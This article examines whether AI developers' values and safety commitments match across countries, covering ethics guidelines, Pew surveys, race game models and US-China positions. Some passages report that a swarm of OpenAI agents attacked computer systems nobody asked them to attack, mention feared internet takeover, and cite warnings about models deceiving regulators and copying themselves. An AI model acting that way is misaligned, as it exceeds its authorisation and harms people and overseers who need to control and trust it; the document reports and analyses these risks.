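# Trust between countries in AI development: whether values and safety commitments match across companies and borders

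## Stated values, safety promises and what it means to trust them

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish principles about what they will and will not do with the technology. Some have committees that review projects against those principles, and many have promised to run safety tests before they release a model. These companies compete with one another and work in several countries under different laws. Trust between countries in AI development is about whether a company or government can expect developers abroad to make similar promises and keep them.

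Trust between countries affects what AI companies are prepared to do at home. In 2026 the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause work on the most advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. No company offered to stop first, and the statements came with heavy conditions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on terms that others could verify.

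IBM has an AI ethics board, and Google reviews its products against published AI principles, but one can conclude almost nothing from these facts alone about a developer in Hangzhou or Paris. An ethics board, either inside a company or attached to it, reviews AI projects against the company's stated values. The company sets the board's powers, which cover only that company's projects. Some boards only advise, while others can delay a product, though the management that created the board can usually change its powers or close it. To infer anything about a foreign developer, one would need to know that it has a similar board working to similar values, and that the board sometimes gets management to change a decision.

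A safety framework is a more technical document in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and what it will do if a model has them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies from several countries promised to write such frameworks, so these at least provide something to compare across borders.

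### Who the developers are

Frontier developers build general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies in its 2026 index. Five are American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google, which owns the London laboratory Google DeepMind. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are in Hangzhou, Z.ai is in Beijing and Mistral is in Paris. The institute did not select companies purely by ability, because it wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It also kept DeepSeek, although the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. Other developers, such as Moonshot AI in Beijing, could reasonably have been included.

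The companies also differ in whether they release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral have released many of their main models this way, and Meta did so for years with its Llama series. OpenAI and Google have released smaller open-weight models but sell their strongest ones as a service, and Anthropic keeps its models closed. This affects which safety promises a company can keep, because it can add a filter to a model on its own servers or withdraw the model altogether, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

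### One promise at four levels

Two developers in different countries may both promise to test for dangerous abilities before release. They could match in their published principles, internal rules, actual conduct, and the behaviour of their finished models. A match at one of these levels does not guarantee a match at the next.

Countries can publish similarly worded principles and mean different things by them. China's Ministry of Science and Technology listed six values in its 2021 ethical norms for AI, including fairness and justice, privacy and security, controllability, and accountability. Yang, in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore’s Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*, considers the six in line with international views. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to "uphold the core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to overturn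 the socialist system. A Chinese developer that tests for harmful output therefore has to cover a category that a French one does not. Yang thinks Western democracies are unlikely to base their own regulation on the Chinese framework, which seems right for rules about speech. It is less clear that the disagreement extends to narrower hazards, because governments that disagree about socialism can still agree that a chatbot shouldn't help people make nerve agents.

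A company then has to turn its promise into a procedure that specifies which abilities to test, how much ability is too much, and who decides what happens next. The seven outside experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute found gaps even where a framework exists. At OpenAI, leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives. xAI has thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions, so a model could cross one and still be released. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no framework, and the experts urged Mistral to publish a full one. An outsider cannot tell from this whether those four companies have private rules or none.

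A good procedure can still fail in practice. A team may run its tests late, leave out a hazard, or put little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. With weak elicitation, a model will look safe. The institute's experts recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely. They also noted that xAI's evaluations contained no data on whether its models can do AI research.

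Companies also change their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Between 2024 and 2026, all four also moved away from earlier bans on military use.

Even honest and competent testers can miss an ability that users later find in the finished model, and a customer can retrain a model so that it loses its safeguards, which is easier when the weights are public. A model may also behave tolerably although its developer documents little. The institute's experts gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud an F for risk assessment, the category that covers testing, and gave Meta a D+. For current harms, a category that includes scores on safety benchmarks, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C- and Meta a D-. That category also covers privacy, military work and past incidents, so it is an imperfect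 measure of how models behave. Still, the order of the companies depends on whether one compares their testing or their finished models.

The grades need some care because the institute relied mainly on public information and had to assume that official company reports were truthful. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire, which Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. All of this probably favours companies that publish a lot, and the American leaders publish the most. The institute tried to offset this by giving its experts a guide to Chinese regulation.

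### Trust, confidence and verification

Outsiders can read a developer's principles and try its models, but they see little of how the developer gets from one to the other, so they need some other basis for relying on its safety promises.

Trust is expecting another party to keep a promise without being able to check. Verification consists of measures that let one party detect whether another is breaking an agreed rule. Confidence falls between the two. It is an expectation based on evidence that might not expose a breach, such as a company's past record or a report from outside testers. A government that finds a foreign developer's test results plausible has confidence in that developer, but it has verification only if it could have detected false results.

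People can also trust a developer's intentions but not its competence, or the reverse. Trusting its intentions means believing that its managers sincerely want to keep the promise, and trusting its competence means believing that they can. A sincere laboratory with a small safety team and a close deadline may still overlook an ability in its model that a better-staffed rival would have caught. A published statement of values is mostly evidence about intentions, while outside testing is mostly evidence about competence.

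Trusting the other side's incentives means judging that it benefits from keeping its promise, or would lose too much by breaking it. This trust does not require a good opinion of anyone's character, but it is vulnerable to changes in incentives. Some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a promise if rivals do not keep a similar one. A developer with such a clause can comply fully with its framework and still drop the safety measure because of what a company on another continent did, or what the developer believes that company did.

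### How far the public trusts other countries

Surveys give some idea of how much people trust other countries on AI, although they mostly ask about governments rather than developers. The fullest country-by-country figures come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries and another 3,605 in the United States in the first half of 2025. Pew asked how much trust they had in the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively" (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Respondents could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all, or not sure.

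The table shows the percentage who answered "a lot" or "some" in ten of the 25 countries. The last row gives the median for all 25.

| Country surveyed | Trust in the US | Trust in the EU | Trust in China | Trust in own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | 43 | 13 | 44 |
| Canada | 33 | 57 | 17 | 64 |
| France | 21 | 47 | 17 | 47 |
| Germany | 33 | 71 | 23 | 70 |
| United Kingdom | 37 | 56 | 24 | 57 |
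| Japan | 41 | 43 | 7 | 41 |
| India | 64 | 44 | 27 | 89 |
| Indonesia | 54 | 58 | 64 | 74 |
| Nigeria | 79 | 72 | 79 | 46 |
| South Africa | 50 | 42 | 57 | 64 |
| Median of 25 | 37 | 53 | 27 | 55 |

A median of 60% expressed little or no trust in China, and 48% said the same of the United States. Canadians and the French trusted the EU far more than the United States, despite being US allies, and Americans trusted the EU about as much as their own country. Nigerians trusted the United States and China equally, and both much more than Nigeria.

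Poushter and colleagues found that these answers closely follow people's general opinion of the country in question, so it would be a mistake to read them as informed judgements of AI policy. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Age also matters. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China on AI, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. The word "effectively" also makes it unclear whether a distrustful respondent doubts a government's motives or its ability.

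Pew ran a larger survey of 37 countries in 2026, which is the basis of Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, 35% trusted the United States and 34% the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). China was the most trusted in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, among other countries. These results show that China's low score in the earlier survey depended a good deal on which countries Pew had asked, many of them rich and European. Because the medians cover a different and much smaller group of countries, they are not evidence that trust in China has risen since 2025.

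The ranking changes again when pollsters ask about the AI models themselves. The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026 and found that people trusted models from their own country most, as The Next Web reported in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Japan was the most trusted source overall, with the United States just behind, while China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Most people who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so wide use of a foreign model is poor evidence that people trust its maker.

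Pew's 2025 survey did not include respondents in China. The Public First poll didn't either, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. Neither therefore measured how far the Chinese public trusts American or European AI governance. Public opinion is evidence about what voters might accept from their governments, such as a treaty, but it cannot establish whether a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco ran the tests it promised.

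There are three main views on whether AI developers' values and safety commitments will match across borders, and whether they need to. One is that developers everywhere are converging on the same standards because they face similar hazards and borrow one another's methods. Another is that commercial rivalry and different political systems will keep their standards apart, even if their published documents look similar. The third is that countries can cooperate without shared values or trust, as long as each side gains from a rule and can detect when the other breaks it.

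## The view that developers everywhere are converging on the same standards

Supporters of this view say that AI developers in different countries already publish similar principles, read the same research and sell to many of the same customers. Some dangers of AI would also harm all of them, so they have reason to take the same precautions even without a negotiated agreement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries, after 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments much like those made at the Seoul summit. Alex Colville quoted both men in an article for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, and argued that they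 were too quick to see agreement.

### What published principles have in common

Several studies have counted how often AI ethics guidelines share the same principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. They grouped related terms into eleven principles, counting both "explainability" and "disclosure" as transparency, for example. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Categories this broad make agreement easier to find, since a document about cyberattacks and one about discrimination can both count as avoiding harm. The collection had 20 documents from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, but none from a Chinese issuer.

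Fjeld and colleagues found more agreement in 2020. Fairness appeared in all 36 of the documents they examined, privacy and accountability in 97%, and transparency in 94%. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues report these figures in *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), but they objected that earlier studies had picked documents partly for their prominence. They instead gathered 200 documents from 37 countries and sorted the contents into 17 principles. The five most common were the same in Europe and North America. In Asia, promoting welfare and avoiding harm came fifth, in 74% of documents, and accountability fell just behind to sixth, in 70%.

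Only 11 of the 200 documents came from China, however. The team worked in five European languages, so it could use only Chinese documents that someone had already translated. Translators probably favour documents written with foreign readers in mind, which would make Chinese principles look closer to Western ones than they are.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, avoided this problem. They read 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in the original languages, leaving out international declarations to see how each country describes its priorities at home. They graded the overlap on each type of risk as strong, moderate or weak. The overlap was at least moderate for every major risk except privacy, and strong for the risk that users know too little about the system they are using. This is probably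 the best evidence of agreement between the two countries, but it is dated. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump has since rescinded an important American one, President Biden's executive order on AI.

Overlap at a single date is also weaker evidence of convergence than movement over time. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, treat convergence as movement from different starting points towards a common one, and compare 74 national AI strategies by year of publication from 2017 to 2025. Ethical use of AI was a principle in 68 of them. Explainability and reliability became more common after 2020, which is consistent with convergence. But governments seem to agree less on what ethical use commits them to, since only 23 strategies had a goal concerning human rights and fewer than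 35 included respect for human dignity.

Two documents from May 2019 show how close the wording can be. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, released its AI principles on 22 May. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the Beijing AI Principles three days later. Its partners were several universities and institutes and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). Both texts cover fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* also include respect for human "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights". They include calls for research on the risks of superintelligence and for avoiding a "malicious AI race", which are not in the OECD's principles, but they omit the OECD's commitment to respect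 the rule of law and democratic values.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2021. Its ten principles include doing no harm, fairness and non-discrimination, and safety and security. China and the other member states adopted it, but the United States had already left the organisation.

### How standards spread

A company that wants customers abroad has to satisfy foreign regulators as well as its own. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes how the EU makes access to its market conditional on checks and technical documentation. Once a developer has done this work for Europe, it may find it cheaper to follow the same procedure everywhere than to maintain two. The pressure to standardize is stronger for testing than for content, because a company can easily filter a chatbot's answers differently in each country.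 Developers with few European customers face less of this pressure.

Standards also spread when academics read guidelines from other countries. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a study of Chinese academic papers, found 110 that referred to ethical guidelines. Of these, 43 cited the EU's data protection regulation, 40 cited its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and 28 cited guidelines from the Chinese government. Thirty-seven cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, so a citation is not much evidence of practical influence. Among Chinese guidelines, the academics preferred a set of eight principles to the Beijing principles. A national expert committee issued the eight principles in June 2019, according to the translation in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019).

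In 2019, many Chinese researchers knew the English-language statements on AI ethics, but few people outside China had heard of those from Tencent and Baidu, according to TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019). Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles, had started a database of AI principles from around the world. Chinese and Western documents are therefore probably similar in part because Chinese drafters had read the Western ones.

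People carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, taught at Princeton before moving to Tsinghua University in Beijing. Ya-Qin Zhang worked for Microsoft, then became president of Baidu and later moved to Tsinghua. Both have since joined Western scientists in warning about AI risks. It is hard to tell from careers like these whether a new employee changes a company's safety rules, and an engineer may have little say over them.

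Companies can also copy a respected rival, which is easy when the rival publishes its safety framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, have written a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release, as several American frameworks do. But Faveri and Bhasin warn that governments can adopt similar policies at the same time without influencing one another, because they face the same problem. The same is true of companies. A developer's reason for adopting a test matters for trust. One that adopted it because its own engineers saw a danger is more likely to keep it after a rival drops it than one that wanted to look respectable.

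### Dangers that would harm everyone

A terrorist could use a Chinese model to design a pathogen that kills people in China, and an American system that escaped human control could do its first damage in the United States. Supporters of the convergence view conclude that developers have selfish reasons to guard against such events, whatever they think of one another's politics. The argument is stronger for governments than for companies, because a company bears the whole cost of delaying a release, while most of the benefit of preventing a disaster goes to other people.

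Scientists from China and the West have repeatedly agreed on these dangers. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* bring together researchers such as Yao and the Canadian-based pioneers of modern AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. At their first meeting, in England in 2023, participants called for coordinated global action. In Beijing in 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. In Venice later that year, they described AI safety as a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the meeting with the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell asked scientists from both sides of the Cold War to warn about nuclear weapons.

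In May 2025, a larger group of more than a hundred experts from around the world wrote the Singapore Consensus. They agreed on priorities for AI safety research and pointed out that aircraft manufacturers share safety information even though they compete. A second version, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The 2025 experts deliberately left out policy, so they did not agree on what companies should have to do. Yang doubts that one can separate research priorities from policy, because political and cultural views affect what people count as safe.

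The scientists who sign such statements are self-selected and may not be typical of their colleagues, let alone of company managers. But some hold official positions. China founded an AI safety institute, CnAISDA, in 2025, and its leaders include Yao, Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI is an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs in China, but the appointments are a matter of record.

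By 2026 supporters could also point to government policy. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, lists four dangers that worry all the major powers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. South Korea and China both single out the most powerful models, with a threshold of around 10²⁶ operations used in training. Governments are also moving towards testing models before release and prompt reporting of serious incidents, for which New York's law allows about 72 hours.

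These measures vary considerably in how binding they are. The American executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order concentrates on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing. Manipulation also seems out of place on a list of agreed dangers, because a government that censors political speech and one that protects it can both object to manipulation while disagreeing about which messages are manipulative.

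### Shared words and different meanings

The researchers who found overlapping principles also found that the overlap was often shallow. Jobin and colleagues identified disagreements about what the principles mean, why they matter, what they apply to and how to put them into practice. Few documents explained which principle should take priority when two conflict. For example, a developer might want more personal data to make a model fairer to minorities, while under its privacy principle it should collect less.

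Corrêa and colleagues give an example of how differently organizations can interpret transparency. In its guidelines, Tencent asks developers to explain an AI system's decisions "when appropriate" and to inform users about its purpose and limits. The accounting firm PwC wants people to be able to inspect the underlying model and explore its training data. Both count as transparency, but a company could meet Tencent's standard without giving anyone access to its model or data. Corrêa and colleagues also found that 98% of the documents they reviewed had no legal force and that only about 2% contained practical tools.

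Language differences add to the problem. *Anquan* (安全) is the ordinary Chinese word for both safety, usually protection from accidents, and security, usually protection from deliberate attack. Chinese officials also use it for national and political security. The companies that signed the Chinese safety commitments in December 2024 promised *anquan*, which the official English version translates as "AI safety and security". An English reader who follows debates about dangerous AI might take this to mean tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control.

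Colville compared the promise with a technical standard that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standard requires developers to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement to the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the promise's 17 signatories had contributed to the standard.

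A Chinese developer could therefore keep a promise to test its model for *anquan* by checking that it gives approved answers about Taiwan. Colville's evidence does not establish that the signatories meant only this kind of testing. Some of the 31 risks match international standards, and companies can help write a government's rules without sharing its priorities. But anyone relying on the promise would need to know which tests the developer ran.

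Guo and Zhang looked for the same problem across official texts from the EU, the United States and China. They moved a 15-word window through each collection and measured which terms appeared near "safety" or *anquan* more often than chance would predict. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

log[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] ÷ −log p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain one term, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the terms are unrelated and 1 if they appear only together. The term closest to safety was "health" in the EU (0.517) and "robustness" in the United States (0.383). In China, the term closest to *anquan* was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three regulate different things under the same name, and that technical adjustments cannot align them.

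The study's figures suggest that the three governments emphasise different things, but they do not support the stronger conclusion that the governments cannot understand one another. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows of the American texts, the number a single use of the word would produce as the window slides past it. In the Chinese texts, "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights" (0.225) score almost as high as "stability".

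### Whether agreement on a few severe risks is enough

Supporters of the convergence view can accept that *anquan* includes political control but point out that it also includes severe risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 with contributions from Alibaba and Huawei, covers AI assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control, and the misuse of open-weight models. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese regulators and developers, which makes it more than a diplomatic gesture. The framework also proposes specific measures, such as removing sensitive weapons information from training data and building in ways to shut a system down in an emergency.

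Sundeep Waslekar, president of the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, would limit international rules to the four dangers in the GCSP article and leave everything else to individual countries. In civil aviation and nuclear safety, countries also began with narrow, practical measures and built larger institutions later. On this view, it does not matter that a Chinese developer also tests its models for socialist values, so long as it tests whether they help with pathogens.

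This claim is much more modest than the claim that developers everywhere are converging on the same standards, and it is easier to defend. Its weakness is that companies and governments may not give safety the same priority. Framework 2.0 is not binding, whereas Sheehan and Singer describe control of political content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules. A Chinese company with a small testing team therefore has a legal reason to test for political content first. Other governments may not put safety first either. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before an international meeting on AI governance, governments ranked building their countries' own AI capacity highest, while most other groups chose safety.

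Even on biological weapons, where nearly all governments agree on the danger, each company sets its own threshold. Two companies could therefore get the same result on the same test and make opposite decisions about release.

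## The view that rivalry and political systems keep them apart

People who doubt that standards will converge make two separate arguments. One is that rivalry will lead even well-intentioned developers to cut back on safety if they expect a competitor to do so. This would apply even to two companies in the same country. The other is that developers take on the values of the state they answer to, so an American and a Chinese company will differ even if they aren't racing each other. Letting each side check on the other could reduce the pressure to cut back on safety, but it would not change what either government wants.

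### A game of restraint

Suppose two developers must each either take the time to test and fix a model (restraint) or race to release it. They choose at the same time, without seeing what the other is doing. The table gives illustrative payoffs for each outcome, with the first developer's listed first.

| | Second developer restrains | Second developer races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
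| First developer races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability, in one developer's estimation, that the other will restrain. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, because it pays 4 if the other restrains and nothing if the other races. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3.

A developer that puts the probability at 60% should therefore race, even though it would prefer that nobody did, because racing is worth 2.6 and restraint only 2.4. If both developers reason this way, each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4.

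Game theorists call this an assurance game. If each developer expects the other to hold back, neither has a reason to race. The better-known prisoner's dilemma differs in what a developer gains by racing alone. If that were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding back at any probability. A developer would then race even if it were certain that its rival would not, and more trust would only raise the payoff from racing. To make holding back worthwhile, the developers would have to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing on penalties.

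How much trust they need depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If the only developer to show restraint could partly catch up, and so got a payoff of 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same structure to governments competing to build superintelligence, and calls it a trust dilemma. A government would race because it believes that the first country to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, a rival about to lose might start a war to stop the winner, so both governments should prefer that neither raced. President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), so he seems to have something closer to the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Two governments may therefore disagree about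 which dilemma they face, and one that thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma will discount any promise of restraint.

Companies and governments can also compete together. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games about the future of AI. In most of the games, states raced each other through their companies, though some races were purely between companies and others were directly between states.

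### How far safety falls in a race

Real developers can cut safety by a little or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of n teams chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1 and has a capability c drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

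A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of finishing first by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team is then better off by e. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that event the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

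se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety therefore falls as teams multiply or grow more hostile. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
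|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing how much progress rivals have made can increase the danger. A leader that sees another team close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know how its rivals are doing has less reason to take that risk. This is a problem for the hope that openness will build trust.

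However, this result is narrower than it looks. In the safest case, teams don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was roughly true in 2013, when nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. Developers can now measure their models against public benchmarks, so the last two columns are the relevant ones, and there openness can raise or lower the risk. In the last row, where hostility is moderate and cutting corners gives a large advantage, the risk falls from 56% to 42% when teams learn one another's capabilities.

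The result also concerns information about progress, but a developer could show a rival its safety tests while revealing little about its next model. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe have since modelled technology races between states, as have Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, states can negotiate, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

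They suggested reducing enmity by sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses their model to consider another idea, a promise by companies to share exceptionally large profits. A team that expected a share of the winner's profits would have less reason to take risks to win.

### Why rivals discount cheap promises

A developer in the restraint game might try to raise its rival's estimate of p by announcing that it will restrain. But a developer planning to race would make the same announcement, because it gets 3 if the rival believes it and restrains, and only 2 if the rival races too. The rival can work this out, so it should learn very little from the announcement.

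The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states know their own intentions better than others do and often gain by misrepresenting them. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), he described two ways a government can make its statements more believable. It can sink costs, by paying upfront for something it would not otherwise want, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer if it breaks its word. A developer sinks costs when it delays a profitable release, and ties its hands when it accepts a legal duty with fines attached. A published safety framework is a weaker commitment because the company can revise it, and a competitor clause weakens it further.

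In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd argues that a gesture reassures another state if a trustworthy state would make it and an untrustworthy one would not. He applied this to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev's arms reductions helped persuade Western governments that Soviet aims had changed.

The restraint game shows why a gesture that requires a sacrifice may still fail to reassure a rival. Suppose the rival cannot tell whether a developer is honest or dishonest. An honest developer values racing alone at 3 and prefers mutual restraint, while a dishonest one values racing alone at 5 and would exploit the rival's restraint. Without reassurance, both sides race and get 2. An honest developer would give up 1 to win the rival over, because it would end up with 3. But a dishonest developer would do the same and end up with 4, so the rival still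 could not tell which type it faced.

If the gesture is instead to let outside evaluators work inside the company, an honest developer still loses only 1, in time and inconvenience. A dishonest one might lose 4, because the evaluators would probably discover that it was racing. That would leave it with 1, less than the 2 it gets from an ordinary race, so it would not let them in. A gesture is a useful signal when a developer that means to cheat would lose much more by making it than an honest one would.

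### The American version: democracies should lead

American supporters of the argument from political systems believe that China's government would use powerful AI for purposes that democracies reject, and that Chinese developers could not refuse to help. This argument does not depend on either side misunderstanding the other.

In February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). They wanted companies and governments that share those values to work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and supports national security. Anthropic has taken the same position in a paper on the US and China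 in 2028, arguing that the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI and that the democracies' main advantage is their larger supply of computing power.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combined this argument with a call for restraint. In January, his *The Adolescence of Technology* had called a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, argued that developers must slow down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

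The essay has a three-step plan:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
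- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The promise to admit evaluators is a costly signal of the kind Kydd described. But it would probably reassure American rivals more than Chinese ones, because Amodei's example of an evaluator was METR, an American nonprofit.

As Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, Amodei's plan lets democracies slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, China could pull ahead. Amodei expects Chinese projects to "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", alignment being the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Amodei thinks that even if those projects avoided the risks, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Amodei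 therefore asks the American government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, but concedes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

The alignment claim is weaker than the military claim. The dangerous failure Amodei himself cites happened at an American company, and his essay reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. The military claim does not depend on Chinese developers being careless, but Bauschard objects that Amodei never specifies what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. A better model is not enough to produce drones, which also require factories, minerals and trained engineers.

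Amodei's second essay addresses the domestic side of the plan. It proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, as Mowshowitz describes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

### The Chinese version: containment and monopoly

Chinese officials rejected the September essay within two days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance and serve no one's interest. Guo urged all parties to promote the "open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...".

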